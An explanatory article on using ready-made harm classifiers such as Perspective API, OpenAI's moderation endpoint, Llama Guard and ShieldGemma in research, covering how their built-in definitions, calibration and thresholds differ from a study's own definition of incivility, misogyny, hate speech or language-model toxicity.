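# Using ready-made harmful-content classifiers when a study defines harm differently

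## What does an off-the-shelf harm classifier measure?

An off-the-shelf harm classifier is a model that someone else trained to score or label text for harm and that a researcher uses without retraining. The best known is Perspective API, a free web service that Google's Jigsaw unit opened in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a similar service. Meta publishes Llama Guard, and Google publishes ShieldGemma. Both are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response breaks a safety policy.

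Companies built off-the-shelf harm classifiers to keep harmful text off websites and out of chatbots, but researchers often want to use them to count harmful texts in collections too large to read. They ask how much abuse politicians receive, whether a forum grew more hostile after an election, or which of two language models produces more toxic text. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to measure online discourse in 50 of these papers, to evaluate language models in 61, and to filter training data in 29. Another 83 tested it as a baseline for detecting toxicity or hate speech, and the remaining 18 were critiques.

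Every count of harmful content depends on a definition of harm, and a study that uses an off-the-shelf classifier usually involves two. The target definition is what the researchers mean by harm. The built-in definition is what the classifier in effect treats as harm, which is set by its training labels or policy. The published count follows the built-in definition, even if the researchers give a different one in their introduction.

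### From one comment to a published rate

Perspective's documentation, quoted by a user in a GitHub question, gives "You are an idiot" as an example of a comment that might score 0.8 for toxicity. A team studying incivility towards politicians might find the same comment among the replies to a senator.

The score is based on ratings that strangers gave to other people's comments years earlier. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reconstructs how Jigsaw made its labels. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower read messages, including discussions between Wikipedia editors, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each message without seeing the surrounding conversation, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. The workers also marked whether a message was profane, sexually explicit, insulting,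 threatening or an attack on someone's identity.

People disagree a good deal about what counts as toxic. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave five trained annotators 1,000 tweets and Jigsaw's one-sentence definition of toxicity. One annotator marked 12 tweets as toxic and another marked 103. Merging ten ratings smooths out differences between individuals, but the label still depends on which ten people the company hired.

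Training then adjusts a neural network until its outputs closely match the labels. In the version that Rieder and Skop studied, the network received a comment as a sequence of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Certain words or combinations of words raised the score. The word "idiot" presumably raises it because raters tended to mark comments containing it as toxic. The network has no information about who wrote the comment, to whom, or in answer to what, so an insult to a senator and a joke between old friends get the same score if the wording is the same.

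That number is one of several scores, each between 0 and 1, for attributes such as toxicity, insult and threat. The team has to choose which attribute to use, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that research tends to keep toxicity and drop the rest. The team also sets a threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. The reply to the senator is harmful at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. If a tool has many categories, the team must also decide how to merge their scores. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) compared moderation tools using the highest category score as the overall score, so a text counted as harmful if it looked harmful in any category.

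Finally, the team divides the number of flagged replies by the total number of replies and reports, for example, that 6% were uncivil. When flagged texts are rare, the result can depend heavily on the threshold. Vidgen and colleagues collected tweets to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, including about 3,700 to Ivan Lewis. Two of these scored above 0.8 for toxicity and ten scored above 0.7, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplied the measured abuse by five. It also changed when the abuse appeared to have happened. The timeline for Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, was much steadier.

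### Concept, construct and instrument

Social scientists have faced this problem for decades, because they cannot observe democracy or ideology directly either. In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier separated four levels of measurement, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted their scheme to the evaluation of AI systems. The first level is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a phrase like "harmful speech". The second is the explicit definition that researchers narrow it to, which Adcock and Collier call a systematized concept and Hartmann and colleagues call a construct. The third is the instrument used to measure the construct, such as human annotators with a codebook (written rules for applying the definition) or a classifier with a threshold. The fourth is the measurements that the instrument produces from actual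 texts.

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. They first choose the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they search the research literature for patterns of demeaning wording, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The construct consists of these patterns and a rule for combining them, which is to count how often each one occurs and add up the counts. A member of one of the groups could object that the list leaves out slurs or calling disabled people "inspirational". They could do so without knowing anything about machine learning, which is a large part of the reason to write the construct down before anyone builds an instrument.

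Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate the problem in *Measurement and Fairness* with COMPAS, a system that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. But some people offend without being caught, and police sometimes arrest people who did nothing, so a judge who reads the score as the risk of a new crime is confusing two constructs. A team that reads a Perspective score as a measure of incivility makes the same mistake, in effect defining incivility as whatever Jigsaw's raters would have called toxic.

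The target and built-in definitions can part at several places along the way:

- The constructs may differ from the start. Hate speech attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, while a toxic comment may simply be rude.
- The categories may agree while the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls elsewhere. Inan and colleagues point out that two policies could still set different bars even if their taxonomies, the lists of harm categories, lined up perfectly.
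- The labels may depart from the published definition, as they do for Perspective, whose raters worked from somewhat different wording.
- The texts may be of another kind. A model that learned from website comments may have to score parliamentary speeches or a chatbot's answers.

Because of that last possibility, researchers can't assume that a tool that worked well in one study will work in the next. Wallach and colleagues say researchers may reuse an existing instrument if they can show that it is valid enough for the new purpose, and they call for a new validity check in every new context.

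Two quantities describe how well a classifier serves a given target definition. Sensitivity is the share of texts harmful under that definition that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of texts harmless under it that the classifier flags. A maker's accuracy figures supply neither, because the maker tests against its own categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results from 0.95 for sexual content down to 0.64 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. A researcher can use those figures to see which of OpenAI's categories the classifier handles less reliably, but not to work out how many uncivil replies to a senator it would catch.

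### What the main tools count as harm

Most of the makers publish their definitions: Jigsaw in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, OpenAI in *Moderation*, Meta in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and Google in the *Model Page* for ShieldGemma. Detoxify, the most widely used open-source alternative to Perspective, has no definition of its own. Hartmann and colleagues note that it inherits Jigsaw's construct, because its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran.

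| Tool | Built-in definition or categories | Text it was built for | Can users change the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxicity: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment, likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Further attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat, sexually explicit | Comments on websites and forums | No. Users choose attributes and thresholds |
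| Detoxify | Jigsaw's toxicity construct, learned from its competition data | Online comments | No, short of retraining |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint (omni-moderation) | Thirteen categories: harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence, plus seven narrower versions of these, such as threatening hate | Text and images that pass through an application, from users or from a model | No. Users can set their own thresholds on the scores |
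| Llama Guard 4 | Fourteen categories: violent, non-violent and sex crimes; child exploitation; indiscriminate weapons; hate; self-harm; sexual content; defamation; privacy; intellectual property; specialized advice; false election information; code interpreter abuse | Prompts to a chatbot and its responses, with or without images | Yes, by rewriting the categories in the prompt |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B and 27B) | Four harm types: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit information | Prompts to a chatbot and its responses | Yes, by rewriting the guideline in the prompt |

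"You are an idiot" is harmful under some of these definitions but not others. It is toxic by Perspective's definition. It plausibly counts as harassment under OpenAI's category, which covers harassing language towards any target, and under ShieldGemma's guideline, which covers abusive content aimed at another individual. Llama Guard 4 has no category for ordinary insults. Its hate category concerns protected characteristics and negative stereotypes, so the comment is safe by that wording. A team that used Llama Guard 4's default categories to measure incivility would miss most of it.

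Other texts can break a policy without being toxic. Meta's list forbids specialized financial, medical or legal advice, so a polite and correct answer about the dose of a medicine can violate it. OpenAI's violence category covers content that depicts death, violence or injury, and the company's guide shows a frame from a war film that scored 0.86 for violence. Flagging that frame may be right for an app aimed at children, but in a study of incitement it would be a false positive, as would flagging much war reporting.

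Even categories with the same name are defined differently. ShieldGemma's hate guideline protects people on the grounds of age and veteran status, among others. Neither ground appears in OpenAI's list or Meta's, and only Meta's includes serious disease. Vicious abuse of pensioners therefore counts as hate speech under ShieldGemma's guideline but as harassment at most under OpenAI's, which assigns hateful content about unprotected groups, such as chess players, to harassment. Google's page is also inconsistent, because its sample prompt for ShieldGemma uses a shorter definition of hate that omits age and veteran status.

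A classifier's definition of harm also depends on its version. The first Llama Guard, from 2023, had six categories. Under its unusual guideline on suicide, any response to a user who expressed an intent to harm themselves counted as inappropriate if it did not link to health resources, however supportive it was. The current version has fourteen categories with new wording, so the name "Llama Guard" alone does not identify a definition. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 is a safety model for images, so the first generation is still the one for text, despite its lower number.

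The last column of the table separates the older services from the newer guard models. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard partly because the older services each enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers. A guard model takes its policy as input along with the conversation, so a researcher can in principle supply the study's own definition of harm. However, Google warns that ShieldGemma, one such model, is "highly sensitive" to how users describe the safety principles.

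### What the scores mean

Jigsaw presents the score as a probability. In the documentation quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that the score does not measure severity, which users easily miss. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers overlook.

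The score is also a poor estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are toxic. Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalises them against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, which is true of hardly any real collection of comments.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Assume, generously, that the scores are exactly right on the balanced dataset. Of 1,000 texts there with a score of 0.8, 800 are toxic and 200 are harmless. Now move to a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic. Toxic texts are a tenth as common as before (5% against 50%), and harmless ones are 1.9 times as common (95% against 50%). The 800 shrink to 80 and the 200 grow to 380. Of the 460 texts that now score 0.8, only 80 are toxic, or about 17%. In general, for a score *s*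 and a true share of toxic texts *p*, the probability that a text is toxic is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)).

It equals *s* only when *p* is one half. The formula also assumes that toxic and harmless texts on the forum resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, so the real error may be larger or smaller.

Vidgen and colleagues measured the gap on the election tweets. They drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of Perspective's scores, had five people label each one, and compared the majority label with the score. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic, so adding up raw scores would have greatly overstated the amount of abuse.

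On the same tweets, Perspective scored a randomly chosen toxic tweet above a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. The order of the scores is therefore informative, but the distances between them are not. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a text is twice as likely to be toxic as one that scores 0.4, or twice as bad. Order is enough for a moderator who reviews the highest-scoring texts first, but not for someone estimating how common abuse is. Vidgen and colleagues understand Jigsaw's normalisation as serving moderators, by keeping 0.8 a sensible cut-off when the company updates its models.

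Long texts are a further problem because Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input. Hartmann and colleagues report that the published documentation does not mention this limit. The R package *perspective* gives the maximum request size as 3,000 bytes, or about 3,000 characters of plain English. A user could thus submit a post of that length and receive a score without any warning that five-sixths of the text had no influence on it. Short tweets fit within the 501 characters, but forum posts, speeches and chatbot answers often do not, so a text that is courteous for a paragraph before turning abusive can be scored as courteous.

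The other tools' scores mean different things. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrates its scores to reflect how likely a text is to match the category. This improves on Perspective, but the likelihood still refers to OpenAI's category and is most reliable for texts like those OpenAI used for calibration. ShieldGemma's score is the probability that the model's answer to the policy question begins with "Yes". Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the text violates. Researchers who want a number can use the probability the model gave to that first word.

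### Why small teams reuse these tools

Despite these reservations, the classifiers are popular, in large part because they save money and time. Perspective was free, accepted raw text and answered in about a tenth of a second. At that speed, one researcher with a sufficient quota could score a million comments in little more than a day. OpenAI's endpoint is also free, and Llama Guard 4 runs on a single GPU.

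Labelling by hand is slower and more expensive than using a ready-made classifier. For *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024) used 523 annotators to label 8,000 tweets according to their own definitions of six categories, from profanity to self-harm. They acknowledge that Perspective and OpenAI's service are attractive to someone who has to filter a large dataset, but they object that users can hardly customise these services, that the categories leave gaps, and that the data has to go to an outside company's servers.

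Hand labelling can also harm the people who do it, because they have to read threats and slurs for hours. Wallach and colleagues count distress and burnout among annotators as consequences that researchers should weigh when they judge a measurement. A small team that uses a classifier can spare its students most of that reading.

Using Perspective also made results easier to compare. Researchers had built it into RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, two widely used benchmarks for language models, and used it in many studies of political incivility. A new paper that used it could compare its results with earlier ones, and reviewers were familiar with the tool. Hartmann and colleagues think each use made the next one easier to justify, and they doubt that researchers chose Perspective because it was the most valid instrument. Quality still played some part, since Perspective outperformed models built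 by academics in tests on real-world data, even though it was poor at detecting hate speech.

Perspective, which is widely used, will stay in service only until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for larger quotas in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the service closes, nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective or check old scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, and they urge other researchers to archive their own scores before the end of 2026, with the query date and threshold. A team in the middle of a long-running study has a harder problem, because it will need another classifier for new texts. Detoxify would keep the team close to Jigsaw's idea of toxicity,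 but it covers seven languages instead of eighteen. Switching to OpenAI's endpoint or a guard model on its default policy would also change the team's definition of harm.

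## What goes wrong when a toxicity score stands in for another kind of harm?

Toxicity scores mainly reflect hostile wording. A study that uses them to measure incivility, misogyny or hate speech therefore tends to count rude texts that its own definition treats as harmless and to miss harmful texts that are politely worded. Several teams have measured these errors by having people label texts under the intended definition and comparing the labels with a classifier's output.

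Researchers who use a toxicity score to measure another kind of harm do not always acknowledge the difference. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues found that those who use a narrower attribute, such as identity attack as a proxy for hate speech, typically do. Others say they are studying hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measure toxicity and never mention the difference. One of the review's examples is *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022), which applied what it describes as a validated classifier to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and reported a 23% rise in incivility over a decade. Whether that figure describes incivility depends on how well toxicity tracks it in politicians' language.

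### Political incivility

*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on transcripts of three American television news programmes from 17 days in February 2019. One reader marked the speaking turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. Research assistants then cut 219 snippets of about 200 words, most of them around those turns and some at random. Two new raters scored every snippet on four ten-point scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated.

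| Programme | Average human rating of snippets (10 = most uncivil) | Average Perspective score of snippets | Uncivil turns per show, by the human reader | Turns per show that scored 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannity (Fox News) | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| The Rachel Maddow Show (MSNBC) | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS NewsHour | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Human raters and Perspective both ranked Hannity as the least civil programme, but Perspective reversed the raters' order for the other two. Sarcasm explains part of the reversal. In one snippet, Maddow mocks the president for proposing fireworks on the Fourth of July and predicts that he will soon claim to have invented baseball and rap music. The raters gave it 7.63 out of 10 for incivility, but its Perspective score was only 0.10 out of 1. A Hannity snippet that calls journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen"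 scored 0.80 on Perspective because its insults resemble those in online comments.

Perspective also scored PBS too high. To find out why, Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered WORD to themselves". The words "gay", "Muslim", "women", "killed" and "rape" each pushed at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. So did "Dick", which on these programmes was always somebody's name. Another 325 inoffensive words, including "you", "she" and "child", raised the score by less. A moderator looking for the worst comments can ignore such small increases, but they matter when scores are averaged over a whole programme, because a sober news bulletin is full of these words.

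The snippet averages do not describe the programmes as a whole, because the team picked out uncivil passages. The snippets are about 1,000 characters or longer, so if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, the classifier scored only half of each one. But the reversal also appears in the last column of the table, where Perspective scored each speaker's turn separately.

Tweets by members of Congress should suit Perspective better than television does, since they are short and written for an online audience. In *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for these tweets with human coding of political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that the highest F1 found at any threshold was 0.33.

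F1 combines sensitivity with precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful under the target definition:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

Perspective's F1 score for detecting uncivil tweets was at most 0.33 at any threshold. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged. It stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier has an F1 of 0.33 if both are a third, or if it catches every uncivil tweet but four out of five of its flags are wrong. So at every threshold, either about two-thirds or more of the tweets Perspective flagged were civil, or it missed about two-thirds or more of the uncivil ones.

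How bad Perspective's F1 score is depends on how common incivility was in the sample. Flagging every tweet gives perfect sensitivity and a precision equal to the share of uncivil tweets. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would yield an F1 of 0.33, and Perspective would have been no improvement. If 5% were uncivil, it would yield only 0.10.

Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, analysed 13.8 million tweets by parliamentarians in 26 countries. About 22% contained some incivility, while the share with severe incivility rose from 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022. Either share is plausible as a measure of incivility, depending on the codebook. They doubted that the usual automated measures, trained on English web text, were valid for politicians in other languages, so they used a large language model and checked its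 labels against human coding.

### Misogyny

After the actress Amber Heard accused her then husband, Johnny Depp, of domestic violence in 2016, many Twitter users turned on her. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, studied the 5,000 most retweeted tweets from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned her account. Two annotators labeled them using eleven classes of misogyny. Four classes were explicit, such as insults and calls to punish her. Seven were implicit, such as sarcasm, doubts about her honesty and shows of support for Depp. The annotators judged 35.6% of the tweets explicitly misogynistic and another 30.3% only implicitly so.

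Perspective's average toxicity score was 0.572 for explicit misogyny, 0.493 for implicit misogyny and 0.193 for the remaining tweets. The two misogyny averages look close, but explicit tweets clustered above 0.7, which Strathern and Pfeffer give as Google's recommended threshold. Implicit tweets were spread almost evenly over the whole range, with more at the bottom than at the top, so that threshold would miss most of them. One tweet thanked Heard "for proving that male victims will never be taken seriously" and scored 0.28.

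The average of 0.493 may even overstate how well Perspective detects implicit misogyny. It equals the unweighted mean of the averages for the seven implicit classes, and a tweet could belong to several classes at once. Tweets with implicit misogyny often also contained open abuse, which would have raised the class averages, so purely implicit tweets may well have scored lower.

Some of the low scores, however, are not really errors. The annotators looked at images, linked websites and videos that Perspective never received. They also used a broad definition of misogyny. Their sample tweet for the class "demonstration of power" demands justice for Depp outside a film studio, and the one for "taking a position" calls Heard the perpetrator instead of the victim. A team with a narrower definition might see these tweets as taking sides in a dispute between two people, and then a low score would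 be correct.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, tested whether a model trained to recognise harmful language in general can also recognise misogyny. The dataset consists of 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving the Polish influencer Anna Lewandowska. Two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled every comment, and an expert resolved their disagreements. The final labels were misogynistic for 377 comments, stereotyping women without open hostility for 44, and neutral for 446.

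Gajewska trained two language networks, BERT and HerBERT, on 800 comments from a Polish dataset of general harmful content from the site Wykop.pl. On other comments from that dataset, BERT had an F1 of 0.875 and HerBERT 0.830. On the misogyny data, their scores fell to 0.568 and 0.507. These F1 values average the results for harmful and neutral comments, so HerBERT did hardly better than a coin toss, which would score about 0.5. When trained on the misogyny comments instead, the two networks reached 0.753 and 0.760.

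If the 174 test comments had the same ratio of harmful to neutral as the full dataset, the published accuracies and F1 values imply that BERT missed more than half of the harmful comments, and that HerBERT missed just over a quarter but flagged about two-thirds of the neutral ones. Both networks were trained on the same general labels.

Two Polish guard models, neither trained on the misogyny data, did better. HerBERT-Guard's F1 was 0.686 on that data, compared with 0.749 on the Wykop comments. Bielik-Guard's fell further, from 0.875 on the Wykop comments to 0.632 on the misogyny data, even though its hate category explicitly covers gender discrimination. A model may therefore not detect the target harm well even if its taxonomy includes it.

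Gajewska's test changed the definition of harm, but it also used comments from another site, all about a single controversy. The labels are debatable too. When an expert independently labelled 100 of the comments, GPT-5.5's labels matched the expert's on 79 and Grok-4.3's on 73.

### Hate speech

The broadest comparison is an audit of five commercial moderation services. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They used four datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Perspective's errors varied enormously:

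| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful texts that Perspective missed | Harmless texts that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Longer website comments, mostly explicit | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, mostly explicit | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| SBIC | Real posts with implied stereotypes | 55% | 21.8% |
| ToxiGen | Largely machine-written statements that demean groups without slurs | 75.4% | 1.2% |

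Perspective did best on Civil Comments, which is the dataset closest to its training material because Jigsaw had the comments labelled for toxicity. On ToxiGen it missed three out of four hateful texts. A typical example ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin and contains no slur, insult or named group. Other services also did poorly on such texts. Amazon's missed 8.1% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 51.9% of those in ToxiGen.

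Part of Perspective's failure on ToxiGen comes from the threshold. Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also raised some false alarms. On HateXplain that figure was only 70%, and Perspective already flagged 42.3% of harmless posts. A lower threshold there would have flagged even more of them.

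*Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to the situation of a small team that has its own definition and has to choose a tool. The test used 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers, 329 of which human annotators had labelled as hate speech. The definition came from the newspapers' rules of conduct and covered racism, sexism and antisemitism, but also extremist content, vulgar language, insults, threats and harassment. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint applied their built-in definitions, while OpenAI's language model GPT-4o received the newspapers' definition in its prompt. The last row shows a BERT model trained on other comments from the same collection, labelled under the same definition.

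| Classifier | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.38 | 47% | 15% | 0.46 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 28% | 5% | 0.38 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 70% | 30% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o with the definition and four examples | 69% | 17% | 0.59 |
| BERT model trained on the newspapers' definition | 85% | 46% | 0.47 |

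At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective found six of the 329 hateful comments. Jigsaw recommends thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9 for research, so a team that followed this advice could have concluded that these newspapers had almost no hate speech. Even at 0.38, Perspective missed more than half of the hateful comments. OpenAI's endpoint found about as many of them as GPT-4o did, but it flagged far more harmless comments. This may be partly because Weber and colleagues counted a comment as hateful if the endpoint flagged it in any category, including self-harm and graphic violence.

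GPT-4o had the best F1, but the experiment does not show how much of its lead came from the definition, because Weber and colleagues never ran it without one and it is also a different kind of model. The human labels were also open to question. Annotators reviewed 313 comments whose human labels differed from GPT-4o's and changed 201 of those labels. GPT-4o's results then improved sharply, but Weber and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing only these comments may have biased the new labels in its favour.

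The results for OpenAI's endpoint predate the company's current moderation model. Weber and colleagues used the June 2024 version, and the audit's comparisons date from the spring and summer of that year.

### Which texts do the classifiers misjudge?

The same kinds of text cause problems in all three areas. For the audit, Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 2,014 errors from two of the datasets and sorted them by apparent cause. They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raised or lowered a score.

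**Rude but harmless texts score too high.** Harmless uses of slurs accounted for 23% of Perspective's false alarms in the audit, and other profanity for 6%. A tweet that mocked Heard over an incident in Depp's bed scored 0.69, although Strathern and Pfeffer note that one could read it as a joke. PBS guests also used strong language without being uncivil. For example, a teacher called arming teachers the "stupidest" idea they had ever heard. Jigsaw's labelling scheme encourages such errors. Under its published definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive someone away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review, annotators could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone.

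**Polite but harmful texts score too low.** The audit attributed 24% of Perspective's misses to implicit hate. Friendly words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among those that did most to pull hateful ToxiGen statements below the threshold. Classifiers also missed hate when the writer used an unfamiliar name for the targeted group. Researchers may share this blind spot. Snurb's conference report, *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (2024), describes a 2024 talk in which Patrícia Rossini observed that empirical work on incivility tends to look for blatant forms such as name-calling and profanity.

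**Classifiers can mistake counterspeech and reclaimed slurs for attacks.** Counterspeech challenges hate, often by repeating the words it objects to. In the audit, it made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms. The audit's sample contained no such errors by Perspective, but earlier studies cited in the 2026 review found that Perspective overflagged reclaimed slurs too. Classifiers that see only the text struggle to tell these uses from attacks, because the difference lies in who is speaking and to whom. A study of hate on a forum could therefore count people who object to the hate along with those who spread it.

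The percentages are rough because the two coders judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms were hateful and that 11% of its supposed misses were not hateful. They were unsure about roughly another tenth of each.

### Inaccuracy and mismatch

A classifier is inaccurate if it misjudges texts by its built-in definition. Even an accurate classifier is mismatched if the study needs a different definition.

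Some of the errors above are plainly inaccuracies, since no sensible definition of toxicity covers "They whispered gay to themselves". In the audit, replacing a majority term with "gay" in an otherwise identical sentence raised the score by 0.24 on average. Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review cites a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. When Weber and colleagues did not specify that the comments were in German, Perspective returned error messages for some insults in dialect, and those insults then counted as harmless.

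Maddow's joke about the fireworks is more likely a case of mismatch than of inaccuracy. Someone rating website comments could reasonably find nothing toxic in it, while someone rating the civility of political television hears contempt. Better training data or a larger model may make the classifier more accurate but won't fix the mismatch, because even a perfect toxicity classifier would give the joke a low score if Jigsaw's raters would have.

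Most of these comparisons cannot separate the two problems, because the researchers labelled their texts only under the target definition. Separating them would require labelling the same texts under both definitions, so the evidence is indirect. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators labelled British election tweets under Jigsaw's own definition, and Perspective ranked the toxic tweets above the harmless ones about 90% of the time. Gervais and colleagues could not get Perspective's F1 above 0.33 on congressional tweets labelled with an incivility codebook. The contrast suggests that mismatched definitions cause much of the error, but the two teams used different tweets and different measures. The audit's gap between Civil Comments and ToxiGen also suggests this, but there too the kind of text changes along with the definition.

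Gajewska's results show that classifier inaccuracy matters too. BERT and HerBERT learned from identical labels, so a difference in definition cannot explain why one mostly missed misogyny and the other mostly flagged neutral comments.

A classifier whose definition of harm is closer to the study's is not always the better choice. In Weber and colleagues' test, the BERT model was trained to apply the newspapers' own definition, but its F1 of 0.47 was no higher than that of OpenAI's endpoint, which was not. Some of the BERT model's many false alarms occurred because its developers had set its threshold to catch as much hate as possible.

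The strongest evidence in Perspective's favour comes from real-world tests by Tonneau and colleagues (2025), cited in Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review. Perspective was poor at detecting hate speech, but academic models were worse. The reason may be the training data. Perspective was trained on 38 million records, whereas academic datasets can be small and lopsided. According to the 2025 audit, one person wrote 70% of the sexist tweets in a dataset by Waseem and Hovy, and one person wrote 90% of the racist tweets. A model trained on these tweets may learn those authors' habits and fail to recognise sexism or racism in other people's writing.

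## What goes wrong when the classifier grades a language model?

Researchers also use harm classifiers to test language models. They send a model a set of prompts, run a classifier on the answers and report the share that it flags, so which model looks safer depends on how the classifier defines harm. Perspective's definition comes from people who rated website comments, and a guard model's comes from a company's rules for chatbots. Either may differ from what a study means by a harmful answer.

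### From comments to model output

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) were the first to use Perspective to grade language models, in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They scored the continuations with Perspective because there was far too much text for people to read.

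One of the two measures in RealToxicityPrompts is the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations 0.5 or higher for toxicity. For GPT-3, the share was 50% even among prompts that Perspective had rated non-toxic. But sampling 25 continuations per prompt magnifies a classifier's false alarms. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of its continuations. If the errors are independent, the model would still appear to produce toxic text for about 22% of prompts (1 − 0.99²⁵).

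Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgements of 100 documents written by people and 100 texts written by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation between scores and judgements fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but one would expect a decline when a comment classifier scores machine-written text.

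Other developers adopted the test. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, used it to conclude that even mild prompts were very likely to yield some continuation that would be "judged as toxic by most people reviewing it". The probability came from Perspective, not from human reviewers. HELM, the benchmark suite, then used Perspective to compare the toxicity of 37 models.

### How generated text differs from comments

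In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) asked what a benchmark designer should settle before measuring harm from a language model, and used Perspective as their case study. One of their questions is who gets hurt. It could be the reader, the people the text is about, someone in whose name the model writes (as when an email program completes a sentence), or society at large (for example, if conspiracy theories spread).

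Perspective defines toxicity by whether a comment would drive its readers out of a discussion. But of the 17 language model benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues examined, 14 measured harm to the people the text describes. A polite paragraph that presents an ethnic stereotype as fact can hurt members of that group who never see the conversation, even if the person who asked for it has no reason to leave.

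Whether text is harmful depends on the surrounding text, the application and the social setting. Rauh and colleagues give the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence is harmless after the first but alarming alone, so a benchmark that scores short fragments can make harmless text look toxic. A quotation that belongs in a news summary may be out of place in a customer service chat. The social setting includes the norms of the people who labelled the training data, and a developer who reuses Perspective adopts those norms and cannot change them.

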